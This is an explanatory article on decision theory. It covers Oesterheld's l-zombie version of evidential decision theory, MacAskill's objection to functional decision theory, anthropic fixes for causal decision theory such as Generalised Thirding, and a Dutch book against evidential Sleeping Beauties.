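Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, commented that the original UDT already seemed to handle naturalized induction in this way. A UDT agent chooses what its source code should output for each possible input, and considers the consequences in every world that contains something logically related to that code. Dai said he had meant UDT as a variant of EDT, although people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mostly preferred a causal version. LZEDT seemed more complex to him, and he asked what it added.

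Oesterheld replied that he had known that logical decision theories avoid the bridge, and that LZEDT is probably equivalent to the most natural evidential one. But he listed some differences from UDT. As far as he knew, UDT had not been fully formalized, because its counterfactuals came from an unspecified "mathematical intuition module", while LZEDT seemed easy to specify. He added that this assumed a solution to naturalized induction, which is awkward because LZEDT was meant to do without one. An LZEDT agent also chooses single actions, while agents using later versions of UDT choose whole policies. And it isn't logically updateless, meaning that it doesn't set aside what it has learned by calculation. If counterfactual mugging used a digit of pi instead of a coin, an LZEDT agent that had already worked out the digit would presumably refuse to pay.

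He said the main difference was that he looked beyond EDT because of the bridge, not because of medical cases like the smoking lesion. But he granted that some of the motivations in Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) were related to his own.

An earlier LessWrong discussion considered whether UDT solves the problem of naturalized induction. One participant thought that a UDT agent could simply encode its sensory data in a digital format and look up the best output. Another asked what would happen when the agent acquired a new sensor, and said that this approach at most turned one part of a large problem into an unsolved problem about UDT. The same question arises for LZEDT, which takes the l-zombie's observation o as given.

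LZEDT also inherits the five-and-ten problem from EDT. Suppose you can take either $5 or $10, and you reason about your own program until you are certain you will take the $5. The probability of taking the $10 is now 0, so EDT can't say what the world would be like if you took it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write EDT's formula so that it doesn't consider actions with probability 0. That leaves the $5 as the only option, so you take it. Using a logical "if" instead of a conditional probability doesn't help, because "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true of anyone who doesn't take the $10. A physical agent can perhaps keep a little doubt about what it will do, because hardware sometimes fails, but an l-zombie has no hardware, and its choice is a mathematical fact that a good enough reasoner might prove.

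### MacAskill's objection to functional decision theory

Oesterheld says in the post that the bridge problem doesn't affect logical decision theories. Two years later, MacAskill used Oesterheld's premise against one of them in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

Under FDT, you treat your decision as the output of a mathematical function and imagine that everything that depends on this output changes with it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare you and a predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one gives 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, because they compute the same function. But if both happen to be pink and one had been green instead, the other would still be pink. Under FDT, you take account of the shared function and ignore the shared colour. This is how you can take one box in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has a model of you,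 and still smoke in the smoking lesion case.

MacAskill replies that there is no fact about which systems share a function. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like yours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when yours doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means in that country. If it means "negative", the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates the result, but if it means "positive", only the notation differs. Nothing about the machines themselves determines which reading is right. So when a predictor simulates you, FDT recommends one box or two depending on how you interpret the simulation's outputs.

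A theory of computation might settle the matter, but MacAskill points out that under most such theories, a single physical process runs many algorithms. If some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as your decision procedure, then under FDT you would have to imagine the economy changing along with your choice of boxes.

Abram Demski agreed in reply that this is a big challenge for FDT, and that a good account of computation shouldn't count every algorithm as running everywhere. He was happy for FDT to need a fact about which algorithm a process runs, because he thought he needed one anyway to deal with anthropic uncertainty, and with consciousness too if whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes. He added that Bayesians already accept subjective probabilities in a decision problem, so what would happen if your algorithm gave a different output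 could be subjective too. He granted, though, that more indeterminacy is still worse.

Demski's point about anthropics is close to Oesterheld's argument. If applying EDT or CDT also requires knowing which systems are you, MacAskill's premise doesn't favour them over FDT as clearly as it seems to. Still, the question arises under EDT and CDT only when it's unclear whether something is you, but under FDT it arises whenever anyone predicts you.

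In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) repeats MacAskill's objection and considers an obvious reply, which is to ask only what you would expect to find if you learned that your algorithm takes one box. Bentham's Bulldog rejects this reply because it turns FDT into updateless EDT. You would then take one box even if the predictor merely checked whether you had a gene that correlates with taking both boxes, and you would refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion case. This is a serious objection to FDT, whose supporters value it for avoiding such verdicts. It doesn't work as well against Oesterheld, because LZEDT more or less is updateless EDT and he doesn't think that cases like the smoking lesion refute EDT.

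*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) instead defends a modified FDT. You start with the action CDT recommends, then look for isomorphisms between your decision process and parts of the world, meaning ways of relabelling inputs and outputs that make the two match. You act on an isomorphism only if doing so has a higher expected utility than CDT's choice, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. MacAskill's calculators match once you relabel the minus signs, and it no longer matters whether they "really" run the same algorithm. Nobody has found a usable match with the US economy.

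This is a good answer to MacAskill, but it doesn't answer Oesterheld, because CDT's recommendation already depends on a bridge. In One Button Per World, the agent in world 2 may match you perfectly, but that doesn't change your choice if your bridge rules out her world.

### Correlation instead of identity

LZEDT needs the probability that the button in world 2 goes down, given that the l-zombie presses, because the −50 applies whoever or whatever pushes the button. It doesn't have to decide which systems are you, or distinguish shared algorithms from other correlations as FDT does. MacAskill's two calculators also pose no problem for LZEDT, because you can infer one calculator's answer from the other's whatever the minus sign means.

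To assign these probabilities, you need beliefs that connect the l-zombie's choice, which is "mental stuff" in Oesterheld's phrase, to the button, which is "physics stuff". You can't observe an l-zombie, and two reasonable people might disagree about whether c₂ is above c₁/50. But that would be a difference in priors, which any Bayesian theory allows. A bridge requires a further judgement about which things are you, even when people agree on every probability about what the physical systems will do.

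Correlation also makes it less important how precisely you describe yourself. An agent who thinks much as you do would correlate well with the l-zombie's program whether you take that program to be an exact copy of your brain or a rough summary of your habits.

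## Why causal decision theory depends more on the answer

LZEDT avoids the bridge by using correlations between an l-zombie's choice and the physical world. CDT can't do this, because it considers only what an action causes. Suppose you add an l-zombie to every world model and evaluate its actions by CDT. The l-zombie has no physical effects, so P(m | do(Z = a)) equals P(m) for every action a. In the example with five worlds, where m₄ is worth 10 and m₅ is worth 4, both actions score 1/5 × 10 + 1/5 × 4 = 2.8 plus the contribution of the other three worlds, which is the same for both. Oesterheld concludes that "LZCDT" would always be indifferent between its actions.

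The problem is not limited to l-zombies. CDT does not count correlation as control, so you can treat another system's action as yours to choose only if you think you might be that system. This is why the bridge mattered more to CDT than to EDT in One Button Per Agent. Both kinds of agent need a bridge to know which worlds are possible, but a CDT agent also needs one to know which systems within a world its choice controls.

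### Redefining causation

One way out that Oesterheld mentions is to "tamper with the definition of causality" so that the l-zombie "logically causes" the choices of its physical instantiations. The l-zombie's choice then determines both what you do and what an accurate predictor foresees, so you take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The new definition loses much of what made CDT attractive. If your decision can "cause" yesterday's prediction, the causal argument for taking both boxes no longer works, and someone who cares only about the physical effects of their actions has little reason to accept the definition.

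It may not remove the need for a bridge either, because you still have to know which physical choices the l-zombie causes. Oesterheld says it causes the choices of its "instantiations". MacAskill objects to functional decision theory on the grounds that no fact settles which systems run the same function, and that objection applies here too. LZEDT can use a probability in place of that fact. A causal theory can't use just any correlation, because then it would be evidential.

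### Perhaps you are the simulation

Another approach keeps ordinary causation and changes your beliefs about who you are. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer investigate what this approach can achieve. They start with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates you to find out what you will choose. The simulation sees the same boxes and has the same thoughts as you, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person.

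If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the opaque box. If you are the real person, taking one box costs you $1,000. With credence 0.5 in each, one box comes out ahead by:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

So CDT recommends one box, and it would do so at any credence above 1/1001 in being the simulation. (The sum counts only the real person's money, so it assumes that the simulation cares about the real person's winnings.)

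Now suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time. Cooper and colleagues model this with a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Judged in advance, taking one box has an expected value of $750,000 and taking both, $251,000. But how confident you should be that you are the simulation is now controversial, because the case has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of each waking. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

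"Halfers" argue that you would have faced the boxes whichever way the coin landed, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2. They split the other 1/2 equally between being the real person and being the simulation after tails, so their credence in being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" give equal credence to being the real person after heads, the real person after tails and the simulation after tails, so their credence in being the simulation is 1/3. The dispute is still open. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends the halfers and argues that CDT is the wrong theory to apply to the puzzle.

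Here the dispute makes no difference to the choice, since taking one box is better by $249,250 for a halfer and by about $332,667 for a thirder. If the transparent box held $400,000, taking one box would still be better when judged in advance, at $750,000 against $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT would agree, since 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 is about $66,667. But a halfer who follows CDT would take both boxes, since 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000. The thirder's probabilities match the average ratio of real to simulated choices, which is two to one, while the halfer's make it three to one.

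### Generalised Thirding

The general version of the thirder's rule, Generalised Thirding, gives each position you might be in a credence proportional to how often you should expect to be there:

P(s) = E[number of times you are at s] ÷ E[number of times you are at any decision point]

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, under this rule, CDT can endorse every ex ante optimal policy when all the dependence in a problem comes from exact copies of you. That is, if you expect to follow the policy everywhere else, no other action looks better to you now. This holds because CDT considers changing one choice at a time, and thirding weights those changes in the same proportions as a calculation made in advance. So if no small change to a policy would improve it in advance, no single change looks like an improvement when you choose.

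Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved a related result for games in which each choice adds to the total payout independently of the other choices. In these games, following CDT always maximizes expected payout for thirders, but not always for halfers.

When choices interact, CDT can also endorse bad policies. In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes on three days without remembering the other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if all three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on both other days. Pressing Right now then gets her $300 instead of $200 if that button is Left, and $100 instead of nothing if it is Right. So under CDT she always presses Right and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have got her $200. Nobody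 disputes her credences here, since there is no coin and each day has probability 1/3.

### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Many things depend on your choice without being exact copies of you. Cooper and colleagues describe each with a dependence function F, which takes your policy and returns the policy you expect that thing to follow. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. But Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and defecting once is enough to incriminate Dorothea.

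In one version, Theodora behaves each time as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea, following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can then treat the problem as one with exact copies. There are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Generalised Thirding gives her credence 1/7 in being the real one.

In another version, a drug sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random, and Theodora's probability of cooperating each time is the square root of the drugged Dorothea's. No fixed number of simulated choices reproduces a square root exactly. Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT) handles this case by considering only small changes to your policy. It requires F to be differentiable, which means roughly that F has no jumps or sharp corners. Suppose you shift your policy a small step ε towards action a. GGT describes the response of F as:

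change in F ≈ ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F)

Here τ(a) is the policy the thing would follow if you chose a while "being" it, and the weight ρ measures how strongly it responds. Your credence in being at a position is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times the position occurs. With one allowed set of weights, Dorothea has credence 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora. Cooperating lowers her utility by 2 if she is herself and raises it by an expected 0.6 if she is Theodora, so the expected net gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. CDT therefore endorses always cooperating, which is also the ex ante optimal policy.

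Cooper and colleagues prove that with GGT, CDT can endorse every ex ante optimal policy whenever the dependence is differentiable, assuming that you can randomize and that the things that depend on you randomize independently of one another. But CDT can endorse any policy that no small shift would improve, and some of these are poor. In the version with three simulations, the best policy for Dorothea is to cooperate about 88% of the time. CDT also endorses never cooperating, as well as the worst available policy, which is to cooperate about 36% of the time.

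If F has a jump, CDT may be unable to endorse the best policy. Suppose a predictor poisoned your wine yesterday if it foresaw any chance that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow it, you also expect the wine to be safe, so drinking looks better if you are the real person. If you are the predictor's model of you, your choice makes no difference, because the real person isn't going to drink. CDT therefore recommends drinking if you have any credence in being the real person. Cooper and colleagues conclude that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can always make CDT endorse the best policy. EDT recommends not drinking, because drinking would be proof that the wine is poisoned.

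### Whether you are whatever behaves like you

In 2017, Oesterheld rejected matching by output as a bridge, because systems with the same outputs can have different experiences. In the 2024 paper, Cooper and colleagues are more open to a similar idea, suggesting that perhaps only a thing's behaviour or function should matter to whether you identify with it. If a prediction will match your action exactly, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy of yourself, even if the predictor never simulates you.

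They don't answer the earlier objection about experiences. They consider such beliefs because CDT does worse without them. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can tell which twin she is, so both defect under CDT. This is a reason to want to believe that you might be the other twin, but it isn't evidence that you are.

GGT doesn't determine how likely you are to be any particular system either. The predictor that is right 75% of the time could instead always simulate you but follow the simulation's choice only 75% of the time. Your credence in being the simulation would then be 1/2 instead of the thirder's 1/3. But taking one box as the simulation would raise the probability of the million by only 50 percentage points, so it would be worth $500,000. Under both models, CDT recommends one box whenever the prize is more than twice the sum in the transparent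 box. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that many different sets of credences fit the same dependence, and that CDT endorses the same policies under all of them.

This helps with Oesterheld's problem because you no longer need a fact about which systems are you. You only need to know how their behaviour depends on your policy, which is much the same information LZEDT relies on. In One Button Per World, for example, a CDT agent that keeps both worlds at probability 1/2 has the same threshold as LZEDT, 1/50, applied to how strongly the other agent's choice depends on the CDT agent's.

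The source of the dependence functions remains an open question. Cooper and colleagues start with a list of the things that depend on you and the function for each, and deliberately leave the mechanism unspecified. They don't explain how to find those things in a bare physical description of a world. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish a predictor from a parasite. If petting a kitten is evidence that you have the parasite, you could list the parasite as something that depends on your policy, and CDT with GGT could then endorse leaving the kitten alone. Many people prefer CDT to EDT because they want to avoid that advice.

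### Carlsmith and Soares on being a copy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that uncertainty about who you are can't rescue CDT. One of his objections concerns selfish agents. Suppose the simulation doesn't care what the real person wins, and the predictor will shut it down as soon as it makes its choice. If you are the simulation, neither choice gets you anything. If you are the real person, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. So CDT recommends taking both boxes, even if you think you are probably the simulation.

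Carlsmith's main case is a prisoner's dilemma between two perfect copies of a computer program. Each copy can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself, and they are certain to make the same choice. Whichever copy you are, CDT recommends taking the $1,000, so both copies end up with $1,000 when they could have had $1 million each. He thinks this is crazy, and that not knowing which copy you are doesn't change that.

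Cooper and colleagues can get CDT to cooperate here, but only by specifying whose money counts. Call the copies A and B, and suppose you want A to be rich whichever one you are. If you are A, sending the money costs A $1,000, and if you are B, it gets A $1 million. At even odds, sending gains A an expected $499,500, the same sum as in Newcomb's problem. But a purely selfish agent wants B to be rich if it is B. Carlsmith anticipates the reply that copies should care about each other, and he seems right to answer that this changes what the agent wants instead of defending CDT.

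He also points out that the copies might be able to tell themselves apart, for example because one has a blue hat and the other a red one. GGT allows for this, since it doesn't require the copies to have the same observations. The drawback is that you must give some credence to being the copy in the red hat while looking at your own blue one.

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, replied to Carlsmith that it is a mistake to ask which copy you are. If several physical systems run your algorithm and have seen the same things, he wrote, there is no further fact about which of them is you. You are the pattern they share, and when you act, all of them act. On this view, the credence of 0.5 in being the simulation isn't about anything, because you are both the simulation and the real person. You should still take one box, but now for the reason logical decision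 theory gives, which is that your choice determines what both the simulation and the real person do.

Soares denies that there is a fact about which copy is you, while Oesterheld doubts that there is a fact about which things are copies. Soares also distinguishes your whole mind from the much smaller algorithm you use for simple decisions. Someone could predict that you will cooperate in a simple game without knowing what you would draw on a whiteboard. So even if Soares is right, you still have to decide how much of you a system must share before your choice is also its choice.

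### A sure loss for evidential decision theory

EDT also has a problem with copies, even when everyone agrees which systems are you. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) describes a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

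Before the experiment, a bookie offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 either way. After "grey" she gets 42 − 20 − 24 = −2, and after "opposite" she gets 2 × (33 − 24) − 20 = −2.

When Beauty wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" has probability 2/3. Under CDT, the second bet has an expected payout of 2/3 × 33 = 22, so she refuses to pay 24 for it. Under EDT, accepting is evidence that she also accepts in the black room, since the two situations are symmetrical. She therefore expects to gain 18 after "opposite" and lose 24 after grey, for an average gain of 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. Her mistake is to count the gain from betting in a black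 room but not the possible loss. Betting there loses money only when the black room is followed by a grey one, and being in a white room rules out that case.

She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she does in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if you see someone treat the person on their left kindly, you also expect them to be kind to people on their right. The same bets also work without memory loss, against two psychological twins who share a bank account, with one in a white room and the other in a black room.

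An LZEDT agent would refuse the second bet, because it doesn't rule out any worlds when it wakes in a white room. Grey and "opposite" stay equally probable, so accepting has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3.
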